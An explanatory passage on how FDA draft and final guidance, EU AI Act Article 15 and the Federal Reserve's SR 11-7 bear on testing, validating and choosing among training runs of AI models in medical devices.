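The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its main advice on testing AI models is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025 whose recommendations are not binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

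In the draft, FDA separates the data used to develop a model from the data used to test it. The agency objects to calling the tuning of a model "validation", because US device rules use that word for evidence that a finished device meets the needs of its intended use. It recommends that:

- companies keep test data away from the developers, and explain how they did so
- test data generally come from different sites than the development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example
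- companies report results for relevant patient groups
- companies that use synthetic data explain how they made it and why it suits the purpose.

By these definitions, a suite that a company uses to choose among runs is part of development, so the company needs other data to support its application. The sections on data and model development also call for a description of the company's tuning results, thresholds and any ensembles, but not of how many tied runs it trained, how much those runs differed under stress, or why it chose one of them.

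Retraining produces a new run, so the question comes up again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, current version August 2025) explains how companies can get advance approval for planned changes to a model. A company could include its stress tests and pass marks in such a plan, so that every retrained run has to pass the same tests. The rules for devices that use generative AI are at an earlier stage. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August asking for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale.

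Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, and must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

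Article 15 sets no pass marks and does not mention choosing among training runs. Xian and colleagues say that the Act contains too little detail to guide testing in particular medical applications, and propose robustness specifications to supply it. A suite like the retinal one could satisfy the article's wording, but so could much weaker tests, unless technical standards require more.

Banks have faced a related problem with the models they use to set prices and measure risk. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management, SR 11-7, advised banks to have models validated with some independence from the people who build them. It also recommended testing models over a range of inputs to find where they become unreliable, and comparing them with alternatives. The guidance has no rule for choosing between models that perform equally well, but medical developers could copy its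 division of roles. The team that trains the runs would choose one using the selection set, and a separate team would hold the confirmation set and decide whether that run passes.
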